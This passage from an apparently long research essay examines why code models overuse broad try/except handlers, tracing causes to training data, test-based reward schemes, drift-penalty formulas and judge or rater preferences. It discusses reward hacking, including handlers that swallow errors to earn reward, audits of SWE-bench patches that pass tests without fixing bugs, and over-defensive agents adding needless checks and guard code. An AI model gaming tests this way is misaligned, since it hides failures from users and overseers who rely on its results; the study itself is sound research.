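The main decisions are about what to sample. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) describes several versions of The Stack v2, including one with near-duplicate files removed and a further filtered one with only 17 languages. The count should use the version the model was trained on, since a careless file that people copied into a thousand projects counts a thousand times in one version and perhaps once in another. Sampling whole projects is also better than sampling single functions, because functions from one project tend to reflect the same programmers' habits. Old code needs care too, because current versions of Pylint can't check projects written for Python 2. Simmons and colleagues left those projects out, but a corpus drawn from an archive may well contain many of them.

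Code from tutorials, Stack Overflow answers and synthetic exercises (tasks and solutions that a model writes for training) belongs in separate groups. Lessons on exceptions contain try/except by design, and some teach the pattern that causes trouble. OpenMV's *Handling errors*, a tutorial for programming small cameras, converts text to a whole number and sets the result to 0 if that fails. A search for broad handlers would miss this example because its handler names `ValueError`. The lesson also has no larger program in which a false 0 could do harm.

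Finally, the investigator has to weight each group by how many times the model trained on it. If tutorials make up 2% of the tokens in a corpus, but the model trains on them four times and on everything else once, they account for 7.5% of the tokens it trains on (8 parts in 106). Developers of commercial models rarely publish these repetition counts, so outsiders can do the full calculation only for open models.

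### Model-written code as training data

Since 2023, models have written a growing amount of public code, which later models learn from. Changes in how programmers name things give some evidence of models' influence on this code. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 22,074 GitHub projects that accompany research papers. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case, which joins lower-case words with underscores as in `get_stock`, rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The models they tested tended to use this style more than people did. But some of the naming trends began before language models were widely used.

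Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, found that newer projects also resemble each other more. They compared names in GitHub projects created between 2015 and 2025 in six languages and found that variety dropped noticeably around 2023–2024 in several of those languages. They describe this as an association and do not claim that models caused it.

Tamura and Tsugawa also searched commit messages for the names of AI tools such as Claude and Copilot. Among projects created in September 2025, they found at least one match in 4.0% of Python projects, with a range across languages from 0.8% for Java to 6.1% for Rust. The true shares are probably much higher, because many people use AI without mentioning it. A rough calculation also suggests a higher share for Python. If models always used snake_case and people had not changed their habits, models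 would have had to write about 15% of the Python code to raise the snake_case share from 40.7% to 49.8%. If models had written only 4%, the share would have risen by 2.4 points. Either models wrote much more than the commit messages suggest, or people changed their own naming, perhaps after reading code that models wrote.

Both studies measure names, not handlers. A needless handler could spread in the same way, and there are reasons to expect it to stay in a project once added. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of fixes to agents' code, cites Rahman and Shihab's finding that people modify agents' code less often than human code, and Duma and colleagues' finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) had no record of human review. Nobody has an obvious reason to remove a handler that never runs during normal use.

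An example with invented numbers shows the possible effect on a later model. Suppose people add needless broad handlers to 5% of functions, models add them to 20%, and models write a tenth of the code in a new corpus. The average rate in that corpus is then 6.5%. If the later stages of training add the same 1.56 in log-odds that took the older model from 5% to 20%, the new model ends at about 25%. Its code then raises the rate in the next corpus a little further, unless developers filter it out. Synthetic exercises can speed this up, because developers can train a new model on exercises written by an older one without anyone publishing them first.

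An investigator should count code from before and after 2023 separately. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so people wrote nearly all of the older code, though earlier tools such as GitHub Copilot contributed some. If the older code has a high rate of try/except in contexts that resemble users' requests, human habits are enough to explain a high rate in a base model. If the rate is high only in the newer code, a base model trained on that code may have learned the habit from models that acquired it through rewards. Pooling the two periods can hide this difference. For example, if 80% of a corpus is older code with a rate of 5% and the rest is newer code with a rate of 10%, the combined rate is 6%, close to that of the older code alone.

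Code should be dated by when it was written. Tamura and Tsugawa grouped projects by creation date but analysed the code as it stood when they downloaded it. For about 30% of the projects they checked, the latest change came more than a month after the project's creation, so a project started in 2019 can contain functions that a model wrote in 2025. The version history gives a better date because it records when each line last changed. The comparison should also stay within one kind of project, since a rise after 2023 could come from people publishing more web services.

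### Removing data and tracing outputs

Even a perfect count would show only that training code and model output resemble each other. Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques*, ran Pylint on 508,707 Python samples from three training sets and on code from a small model trained on them. They concluded that code smells had leaked from the data into the output. But they matched the most frequent smells in the data and the output without testing the correlation statistically or analyzing causes, as *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) points out. A match could also arise because some tasks call for error handling, whoever writes the code.

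Removing the suspect examples gives stronger evidence. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, fine-tuned a small version of DeepSeek-Coder on 4.4 million Python functions from the first version of The Stack. A checker called Semgrep had flagged 4.98% of those functions for faults such as security holes and useless code. The researchers then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model without the flagged functions or those with syntax errors, and had both copies write the same 551,641 functions:

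| Model | Functions with a fault | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 7.09% | −2.57 |
| Fine-tuned on all functions | 5.85% | −2.78 |
| Fine-tuned without the flagged functions | 2.16% | −3.81 |

Removing the flagged functions lowered the log-odds by 1.03 and barely changed the share of problems the model solved on a standard test (51% with them, 50% without). So the faulty examples caused a large part of the faults in the output. The result does not apply directly to exception handlers, because 582 of Semgrep's 686 rules concerned security.

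The experiment also shows that a model can write a pointless construction far more often than the people it learned from, with no reward for doing so. Maintainability faults made up about 20% of the problems in the training set but 65% in the output of the model trained on all of it. Most of the increase came from two faults that were rare in the training set: missing parentheses on method calls, and `if` statements whose two branches do the same thing. The 2.16% that remained after the removal may come from the original model's earlier training, which the researchers could not change, or from mistakes like these.

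Another approach is to rewrite the faulty examples and keep them. Xue and colleagues had a language model clean up the smells in CodeSearchNet, then fine-tuned two models on the result. Smells in the models' output fell by 79.6% and 83.1%. But they compared these models with the originals, not with copies fine-tuned on the uncleaned data. In the DeepSeek-Coder experiment, fine-tuning on all the functions, including the faulty ones, reduced the rate from 7.09% to 5.85%, so part of the larger fall may be due to the fine-tuning itself. Naming faults also made up about two thirds of the smells that Xue and colleagues listed in the original data, and a fall in those is weak evidence about error handling. Rewriting can also break code. In a test on 50 projects, only 91.3% of the rewritten code still worked correctly.

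The hard part of filtering exception handlers is choosing which ones to remove. According to the review *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), filtering suits properties that a parser, rule or test can check before training. A parser can find every broad handler, but it can't determine which ones the program needs. Removing them all would also remove the good examples, and a model trained on the rest might write fewer needless handlers only because it was worse at handling errors.

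Tracing works backward from a particular output to the training examples behind it. The simplest method is to search the corpus for passages that the output repeats word for word. This can identify the source of a distinctive function, but `except Exception: return 0` is so common that a match is only weak evidence of its source.

A second method estimates how each training example affected the model. It uses gradients, which describe how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would alter a probability. For a needless handler, the investigator can compare two versions of the same function, one with the handler and one without, and give each training example *z* the score

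score(z) = ∇log P(z) · ∇[log P(with handler) − log P(without handler)].

A positive score means a small training step on *z* would make the version with the handler relatively more likely. Without subtracting the second version, the highest scores could go to any code about stock levels or databases. If tutorials made up 10% of the corpus but 40% of the thousand highest-scoring examples, they would be a good candidate for a removal experiment.

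The scores are approximations, and they work best when a few examples have a large effect. If a model learned a habit from millions of files, each file's score may be tiny and hard to tell from noise. The method also requires the model's weights and training data, so outsiders can't apply it to the leading commercial models.

Tracing can also mislead about the effect of later training. Suppose a base model learned the handler in `get_stock` from tutorials and wrote it in 5% of functions, and rewards then raised the rate to 20%. A search of the pretraining data would still lead to the tutorials because the model learned the handler there, even though rewards caused most of the overuse.

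## Working out whether test-based rewards favour catching exceptions

Training on test results can reward exception handlers even when developers don't intend it, because the reward depends on how the tests run and how the grader scores a crash. An investigator can therefore answer part of the question on paper, by comparing the scores the same program would get with and without a needless handler. The result depends on the reward scheme. Some schemes score a crash below a wrong answer, some give credit for the share of tests passed, and some give credit only when every test passes.

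### Rewards that score a crash below a wrong answer

An early method for training models on test results, *CodeRL* (2022), used four reward values:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It stops with a runtime error | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

Suppose 40% of a model's programs pass, 30% crash and 30% give a wrong answer. The expected reward is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × (−0.6) + 0.30 × (−0.3), or 0.13. Now suppose the model adds a handler that returns 0 to every program, and 0 is never the right answer. Every crash becomes a wrong answer, and the expected reward rises to 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (−0.3), or 0.22, although no more programs work. To gain the same 0.09 by fixing crashes, the model would have to make another 5.6% of all its programs correct, which is much harder than adding a handler.

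To make training more stable, *CodeRL* subtracts a baseline program's reward from the reward of each sampled program. The baseline is the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. If the baseline crashes (−0.6) and a sampled program wrongly returns 0 (−0.3), the sampled program scores −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3. Training then makes that wrong program more likely.

The size of this incentive depends on how often programs crash. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) sorted the failures of several open models on competition-style problems. About 5% of the failures were crashes, about 60% were wrong output and about 25% were no output. If crashes were 5% of the failures in the example above, they would be 3% of all programs, and catching them would raise the expected reward by 0.009 instead of 0.09. Programs that read files or call other services may well crash more often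 than solutions to competition-style problems.

Sijwali and Saha later designed a graded reward too. Its score for working code is 0.2 if the program is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that crashes before printing anything scores 0.2, and adding a handler that prints an arbitrary number raises this to 0.6, the same gain as going from no tests passed to all of them. The training run was a pilot with a small model and 20 test problems, which is too little to reveal a change in coding style.

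### Rewards for the share of tests passed

If the reward is the share of tests passed and each test runs the program afresh, a crash and a wrong answer lower the reward equally. Catching an exception can raise the reward only if one run covers several tests or the handler's default value happens to be right.

Suppose a program prints the stock levels of ten items, and the grader compares each line with the correct one. The third item's record has no quantity, which raises an exception. The correct level for that item is not 0.

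| Version of the program | Separate run for each item | One run for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| No handler | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Handler returns 0 for the failed item | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the single run, the exception stops the program after two lines, so the handler raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.9. The same happens if an exception occurs while Python is loading the file that every test needs. "Share of tests passed" describes the reward in both columns, so an investigator has to read the code that runs the tests to learn whether a training system has this incentive.

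*RefineRL* (2026) tests a reward that counts only the tests passed before the first failure. This reward penalises a crash no more than a wrong answer. If a program passes the first two of ten separate tests and raises an exception in the third, it scores 0.2. If it catches the exception but returns a wrong default value, it still fails the third test and scores 0.2. If the default value is right and the other tests pass, it scores 1.

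Rewarding a program by the share of tests it passes also reduces the effect of tests that expect an exception. Suppose one of 20 tests takes the database down and requires `get_stock` to raise an error. A program that returns 0 instead loses 0.05 of the reward under this scheme, but loses all of it if every test must pass. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that easy tests often outnumber the rest. The study had the open model Qwen3-8B write programs for a set of competition problems called TACO, and a test was easy if over 80% of those programs passed it before training began. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. Rewards by share then mostly reinforce success on those tests.

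When the reward is the share of tests passed, a program can get a high reward with an approach that will never be right. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests before running out of time. It received a higher reward than a nearly correct program with a small logical error. They also had a model sort the failed programs for 392 tasks into those that a small repair would fix and those with the wrong approach. In 116 of the 318 tasks that had both kinds, the best program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best repairable one. The comparison did not cover exception handlers, but a function that is right on ordinary inputs and whose handler wrongly returns 0 on the rest would benefit in the same way.

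### Rewards for passing every test

The simplest reward is pass or fail. A sample implementation in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs the tests with pytest, a standard Python testing tool, and returns 1.0 only if pytest finishes without a failure. Crashes, wrong answers and programs that run too long all get a reward of 0.0, so an exception handler increases the reward only if the default value it returns passes the tests.

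That can happen by design or by luck. Suppose the tests for this function expect the average of an empty list to be 0:

```python
def average(values):
    try:
        return sum(values) / len(values)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

Without the `try` block, an empty list causes a division by zero and the program fails. An explicit check for an empty list would earn the same reward from the tests as the broad handler, and it would still let the program stop if the list contained text by mistake. The broad handler's advantage during training is that the model doesn't need to predict which input will cause trouble.

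Exception handlers can also reduce reward, because some tests require the code to raise an exception. Suppose 30% of programs fail because of an uncaught exception, and returning 0 would have satisfied the tests in one tenth of those cases. Adding handlers everywhere then raises the pass rate by 3 percentage points. Suppose also that 5% of tasks include a test that requires an exception, and the model passes 40% of those tasks when it leaves exceptions alone. Handlers that catch those exceptions lower the pass rate by 2 points, so the net gain is 1 point, or 0.01 in expected reward. If 10% of tasks had such a test, the loss would be 4 points and the reward would favour leaving exceptions alone.

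Tests taken from real projects are more likely to contain these checks than tests for simple exercises. For example, the test suites that Hora and Fraser ran triggered exceptions in many methods.

Exception handlers may do more harm when a model works as an agent and can run its code before submitting it. An uncaught exception shows the model which line failed, so it can repair the program. If a handler catches the exception and returns 0, the mistake may go undetected, and the model may submit a program that fails the final tests.

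### The schemes behind recent models

Pass-or-fail rewards seem to be the usual choice. *RefineRL* calls them the standard sparse reward in this kind of training, and Wang and colleagues call them mainstream. Li, Liu and colleagues list several projects that reward the share of tests passed in some form, including MiMo, PRIME and CURE. Another, DELTA, starts with the share and later switches to pass or fail. When Li, Liu and colleagues ran experiments with three open models, rewarding the share did not reliably make the models better at coding than pass-or-fail rewards did.

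Two technical reports from 2026 describe the rewards of larger coding models:

| Model | Main reward | Additional rewards and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Test results on short tasks, completion of the task on software projects | Penalties for unfinished runs and malformed tool calls |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Full score only if every test passes | Some credit for tests passed in failed runs, penalties for faults such as repeated text, and scores from a judging model |

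Neither the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) nor the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate penalty for programs that crash. KAT-Coder's error penalties apply to the agent's tool calls, such as a command with a missing parameter. These reports therefore don't support the idea that developers trained models to avoid exceptions by scoring crashes below wrong answers. But they cover only two models, and the developers of the leading commercial models have not published comparable details.

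Even without a crash penalty, the way Qwen's developers made their tests could favour handlers. Their models wrote several candidate tests for each short task, and the developers kept the tests that agreed best with a set of independently generated solutions. Suppose six of ten solutions to the stock problem return 0 when the database is down and four raise an exception. The developers would keep a test that expects 0 because it agrees with more of the solutions. A pass-or-fail reward would then give 1 to programs with the handler and 0 to programs that fail fast. The report doesn't describe this effect, which is inferred from the method, but an investigator with access to the tests could check for it by searching for expected values that only make sense as defaults.

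Faults in the training environment could also lead test-based rewards to favour catching exceptions. An audit of early training runs for KAT-Coder found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated system in which the agent works. The KwaiKAT Team later reduced the rate of wrong feedback from the sandbox to below 2%. If a missing library or a dropped connection would make a correct program fail, an exception handler with a fallback can let it pass and earn the reward. Training would then favour handlers for faults that may never occur on users' computers. The team did not measure whether this happened.

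### When both versions earn the same reward

In most tests, a needless handler probably never catches anything, as with `get_stock` when the database is working. Code with and without the handler then gets the same reward, which is the strongest argument against blaming test-based rewards.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this argument precisely in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*. They study over-defense, meaning defensive actions beyond what a task requires, such as rerunning a test that has passed when the code hasn't changed. A silent fork is a point in an agent's work where the next action could be proportionate or excessive, but every available action leads to the same chance of success. They show in Proposition 1 that a reward for success alone does not favour either kind of action at such a point.

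The proof is short. Suppose the model takes the excessive action with probability *p* and the proportionate one with probability 1 − *p*, and both succeed with probability *c*. The expected reward is

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *c* = *c*.

The result does not contain *p*, so the model's habit cannot affect the reward. The probabilities cancel in the same way for any number of actions because they add up to 1.

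The experiments roughly match the assumption of equal success. Over the training runs of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, over-defensive runs succeeded 97.8% of the time and the others 96.5%. The two groups had different mixes of tasks, so the 1.3-point gap does not necessarily mean that the extra actions helped. At 316 of the 317 points where a successful run first became excessive, neither the excessive action nor the proportionate alternative changed the project's files.

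Luo and colleagues tried to remedy this by rewarding only runs that succeeded without any excessive action, but it failed over 12 rounds of training. On test tasks whose instructions did not state how much checking to do, the share of excessive runs was 59.4% after the starting round and 64.6% after the last. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of runs for each task and learns from the differences between their rewards. In 71% of the groups for this kind of task (74% according to the paper's abstract), every run earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences to learn from.

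Long tasks make this problem worse. If a model acts proportionately 70% of the time at a single silent fork, 88% of six-run groups contain both proportionate and disproportionate runs. With ten independent forks, only 2.8% of runs are proportionate throughout, and only about 16% of groups contain both a run that is and a run that isn't. A reward that penalised needless handlers across a whole program would have the same weakness if the program had many functions.

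Luo and colleagues had more success with ForkDPO, which trains the model on pairs of actions from the same point in a run, one preferred and one rejected. They used written rules to find the first excessive action in a successful run, and usually got the better alternative by sampling the model again from that point. ForkDPO reduced the share of excessive runs from 70.3% to 58.9%, but only to 67.7% when the researchers placed the pairs at random points in the same runs. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer repeated tests and extra checks. The share of runs that needlessly executed the entire test suite barely changed.

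An earlier round of their training also shows that correcting only one fault can introduce others. When the model was trained only on pairs that taught it to do less, it skipped the required test in up to 11.9% of runs on one set of tasks and began adding unrequested guard code on others. Adding pairs that taught it to run required tests removed both effects.

Applying this result to exception handlers is an inference, because the study is mostly about needless test runs and only three of its 368 tasks have a rule that counts unrequested `try` lines. Repeating a test does not change the program, but adding a handler does, and some test may detect the change. The proposition therefore applies to a handler only if adding it does not change the chance of passing.

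Even then, the habit can change for other reasons. The proposition covers the push from one point in one task, but a model uses the same parameters for every task. If handlers increase reward on the few tasks where their default value passes the tests, the model may also start adding them where they make no difference. The habit can also change by chance, because training uses a limited number of samples, and programs with handlers will sometimes pass more often for unrelated reasons.

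If a base model already adds needless handlers to 20% of its functions, rewards that are equal with and without the handlers will not remove them either. A habit that remains after test-based training therefore need not have come from it. Rewards that depend on how the code looks, such as human ratings, can still favour one version when the tests do not.

### Measuring the difference, and the weakness of tests

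How often handlers change test results is something an investigator can measure without training anything. The method is to collect programs that a model wrote for a set of training tasks, find the needless handlers, remove them, and run the tests on both versions. Suppose 1,000 such pairs give these results:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions pass, or both fail | 950 |
| Only the version with the handler passes | 35 |
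| Only the version without it passes | 15 |

Under a pass-or-fail reward, the handlers add 20 passes per 1,000 programs, which raises expected reward by 0.02. The margin of error is about 0.014, so a smaller sample might not show whether the difference is positive. The 950 equal pairs favour neither version, and an average over all tasks can hide a strong incentive in one kind of task. Reporting the difference separately for tasks with files, databases and network connections helps to reveal this.

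No one seems to have published this measurement, but audits of coding tests show that graders accept some wrong programs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs from Python projects. He had a model write patches (sets of changes) that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then compared their behaviour with that of the project's own fix. For 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the project's fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for an average of 57.8% over three attempts. The tasks came from only two projects, and the models were told to get around the tests, so the figures describe what the tests allow, not how often a model in training would exploit them.

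Rajan also checked 873 patches that models had written in ordinary attempts to solve a task. All of them had passed the tests, and developers had used the runs that produced them to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. On a case that the task described, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the reference fix. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A reviewing model judged 60 of the patches (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed them, both models judged 6.4% to be wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% to be wrong. In a similar sample from another training set, R2E-Gym, the first model judged 5.4% to be wrong. No person labeled any of the cases.

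Other audits that Rajan cites found similar weaknesses. One project found ways to pass 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks without solving them, and another rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks after adding stricter tests. Tests can also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found for at least 59.4% of the 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined. Such a test would penalise a program for failing fast if, for example, it required a default value that the task never mentioned.

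Tests favour exception handlers when an exception occurs and the grader hardly checks the result. For example, a test might run a nightly stock update and check only that it finishes. If a misspelled column name raises an exception, a program that swallows it passes without updating anything, while a fail-fast program fails. When no exception occurs, even a weak test may accept both programs, so it doesn't necessarily reward handlers.

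The wrong fixes that Rajan describes in detail include one that recognises the exact path used in a test and one that recognises the test's random numbers. He did not count how many of the 60 relied on a swallowed exception, so the 6.9% cannot be used to estimate the reward for handlers. It is also unclear how much weak tests affect what a model learns. In an experiment he cites, on simple Python exercises, models trained with and without leaky tests differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. But that experiment measured correctness, and a habit of swallowing exceptions could grow while correctness stayed almost the same.

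### Combining the starting habit with the reward

An investigator who has estimated the reward difference can use a simple formula to calculate its effect on a habit the model already has. Many training methods reward success but penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, uses a common form of this objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures this drift. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

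Suppose the model initially adds a needless handler with probability *p*₀ and training can change this to *p*. Let *r*₁ be the average reward with the handler and *r*₀ the average reward without it. Training then maximises

*p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *r*₀ − β [*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))].

At the maximum, a small change in *p* makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives

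ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) + (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/β.

The reward therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting rate. Written with odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*), the result is

new odds = old odds × exp((*r*₁ − *r*₀)/β).

If the reward difference and β are both 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. A habit that starts at 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.68, a rate of about 40%. A habit that starts at 1% reaches only about 2.7%. With β fixed at 0.05, other reward differences give these final rates:

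| Starting rate | Difference −0.05 | Difference 0 | Difference +0.05 | Difference +0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 5% | 12.5% | 51% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 20% | 40% | 83% |

The formula can also help check whether an explanation is plausible. With β at 0.05, handlers would have to increase the pass rate by about 7.8 percentage points to raise a habit from 5% to 20%. If the experiment with 1,000 pairs found a difference of only 2 points, test-based rewards would be unlikely to explain the whole rise under these assumptions.

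It also shows why dividing the effect between data and rewards can be misleading. Suppose a model's rate starts at 20% because of its training data and rises to 40% after the rewards. Removing the rewards would lower the final rate by 20 points. Keeping the rewards but using cleaner data that lowered the starting rate to 1% would bring the final rate down to 2.7%, a reduction of about 37 points. The two reductions add up to more than 40 points because each cause strengthens the other's effect.

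The most important assumption behind these numbers is that training changes only how often the model adds a handler. Real training also makes the model better at choosing programs that pass. Suppose 45% of programs with a handler pass and 40% of those without, again a difference of 0.05. If the model could learn to pick out the passing programs of both kinds, nearly all of its programs would pass, and the odds of a handler would grow only by about the ratio of the pass rates, 45/40, or 1.125. The share of programs with a handler would then rise from 20% to 22%, not 40%. A real model can predict some of its failures but not all, so the result is probably between 22% and 40%.

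The formula also assumes that training includes a drift penalty and continues until the objective stops improving. Some recent methods omit the penalty. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains one model to write tests and another to repair code, sets it to zero for the test-writing model, and Li, Liu and colleagues also trained without it. With no penalty, any lasting advantage, however small, would eventually push the habit towards 100%. In practice, training stops long before that, and the final rate depends on how long training lasts and how large each update is.

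How often the model catches exceptions at the start still matters here. Without a penalty, the expected reward is *r*₀ + *p*(*r*₁ − *r*₀), and its slope with respect to the log-odds is *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀). The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 for a habit that appears in 20% of programs and about 0.01 for one that appears in 1%, so the common habit initially grows about 16 times as fast on the log-odds scale. Rare habits also appear in fewer comparisons. Li, Liu and colleagues sampled 16 programs for each problem. At least one program in the group would contain the handler 97% of the time if its rate were 20%, but only 15% of the time if its rate were 1%.

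Many systems also rescale rewards before using them. The standard version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If 15 programs in a group of 16 earn the same reward and one earns more, that program's rescaled advantage is about 3.9 whether the original gap was 0.01 or 1. This matters most for rewards based on the share of tests passed, where a handler may help a program pass only one more test. An investigator who puts the original difference of 0.01 into the formula could greatly underestimate the push towards handlers. *ExecCritic* turns off the division, so the same test results could have a different effect under its settings.

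## Checking what human raters and reward models prefer

Tests often give a program the same reward with or without a needless exception handler, but in preference tuning a human rater or a reward model judges the code itself. If raters see the handler as a sign of care, they will choose that version more often, and the coding model will learn to write more handlers.

Even a slight preference could have a large effect. Reward models commonly follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

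P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two answers' scores. If raters choose the version with the handler 55% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the formula used above for test-based rewards multiplies the odds of the habit by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A habit that starts at 5% would end at 28%. The actual rise would probably be smaller, because training usually stops before it reaches this limit.

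### Why a rater or a rubric might favour handlers

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people often misjudged code they had not run. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) makes a similar point, that programmers who work with AI often accept code that looks right without reviewing it closely. An `except` block that returns 0 when the database fails is easy to see, but the harm from that false 0 appears only when the failure happens.

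Running the code once may not help a rater judge it. If the rater calls `get_stock` for an item that isn't in the database, the fail-fast version prints an error, and the version that catches the exception returns 0. The second may look better to a rater who doesn't have to use the result to order stock.

Scoring rubrics can also create the preference. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025), a survey of language models as judges of software, lists "Fault Tolerance & Error Handling" among the common criteria for generated code. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) has judging models rate each program's robustness from 1 to 5. Both papers describe evaluation, but developers can use the same criteria in a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of such a reward, a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion.

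Suppose a rubric gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and readability and robustness 0.2 each, and a judging model scores the two versions of `get_stock` like this:

| Version | Correctness | Readability | Robustness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-fast | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| With the handler | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.94 |

Adding the handler raises the score by 0.06, although it makes the program worse. Developers can correct this with a negative criterion, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls a "pitfall". If the rubric subtracted 0.2 for hiding an error from the calling code, the version with the handler would drop from 0.94 to 0.74.

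Other human preferences discourage try/except. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) includes conciseness and low complexity among the things people want from code, and measures complexity by the number of separate paths through a program. A try/except block adds lines and a path. So knowing that a company tuned its model on human preferences isn't enough to tell whether the tuning made the model use try/except more or less.

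A rubric item about exceptions doesn't have to reward using more of them. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 coding instructions that a program can check, and they suggest using the checks as rewards. Four concern error handling, but one of those only requires replacing older names for an exception with `OSError`. The same kind of check could penalise broad handlers, which Pylint already detects.

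### What studies of human choices show

No published study seems to have asked people to choose between two programs that differ only in a try/except block. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers took about 500 real choices by developers in each of three settings (autocompletion, chat and edits to selected code) and had 13 judging and reward models choose between the same answers. Another model marked which answer did better on each of ten qualities. The researchers used these marks to estimate how much each quality changed the log-odds that people, or a given judge, would choose an answer.

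None of the 35 statistically detectable gaps between a judge and the developers involved "Robustness and Error Handling", the relevant quality for edits, or "Error and Context Management", its counterpart for autocompletion. However, one small reward model, GRM-Gemma-2B, gave more weight than the developers did to "Data and Type Management", which includes handling errors gracefully. The gap was 0.379 in log-odds, so doing better on this quality multiplied an answer's odds of winning by a factor 1.46 times as large as it did with developers.

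This is weak evidence against a bias towards handlers. The gap would also be zero if developers and judges liked needless handlers equally, and a reward model trained on those developers' choices would then learn to reward them. The qualities also mix opposite behaviours, since the example of good error handling for edits is a `try` block with a fallback, while the one for autocompletion raises an exception when a file is missing. In the paper's opening example, a judge wanted more robustness than the developer did, but that is a single case.

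Other collections of human choices don't test whether people prefer code with try/except. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts compared 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. CodePrefBench, a test described in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, covers correctness, efficiency, security and general human preference.

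Instructions to raters can matter as much as their own taste. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a public set of human preferences and reports a keyword search of the raters' written reasons. For code, 55.1% of the reasons mentioned correctness and 38.0% mentioned length, while 31.3% mentioned length for general questions. Length probably came up more often for code because the guidelines told raters to look for enough comments. Telling raters to look for error handling could have a similar effect, so an investigator should read the guidelines before attributing a preference for error handling to raters' taste.

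### What judging models and reward models favour

The most direct evidence about judging models comes from *CodeJudge* (2024). Tong and Zhang built a judge that evaluates code without running it, then sorted its mistakes by cause. In 20.75% of the mistakes, the judge had required error handling, such as a check for invalid input, that was often unnecessary. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 53 mistakes, 11 of them of this kind. A reward based on such a judge would favour needless handlers, at least on tasks where the judge required them.

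Jin and Chen (2026) found less of this in a larger study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which classified 4,190 reasons that five models gave for rejecting programs labeled correct. In 14.1% of them, the model invented a requirement, though not necessarily one about errors. Two other categories, far-fetched edge cases and imagined runtime errors, are closer to the habit of overusing try/except. Neither is among the four largest categories, which cover 87.2% of the reasons, so together they make up at most 12.8%.

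Many of those rejections were also less mistaken than they seemed, because the original test code for one benchmark never ran its checks and some programs labeled correct had real bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) found this problem and repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked only for a verdict, the newer models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs that passed a first audit. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 16.0%. After further corrections to the labels, the rates were 3.7% and 5.9%. These rates cover rejections for any reason, so the share that involved error handling in current models is still unknown.

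Judges also respond to features that don't change what code does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that longer variable names and comments declaring the code correct tended to make judges more favourable in all five programming languages it tested. A preference for handlers could therefore be part of a wider preference for code that looks thorough.

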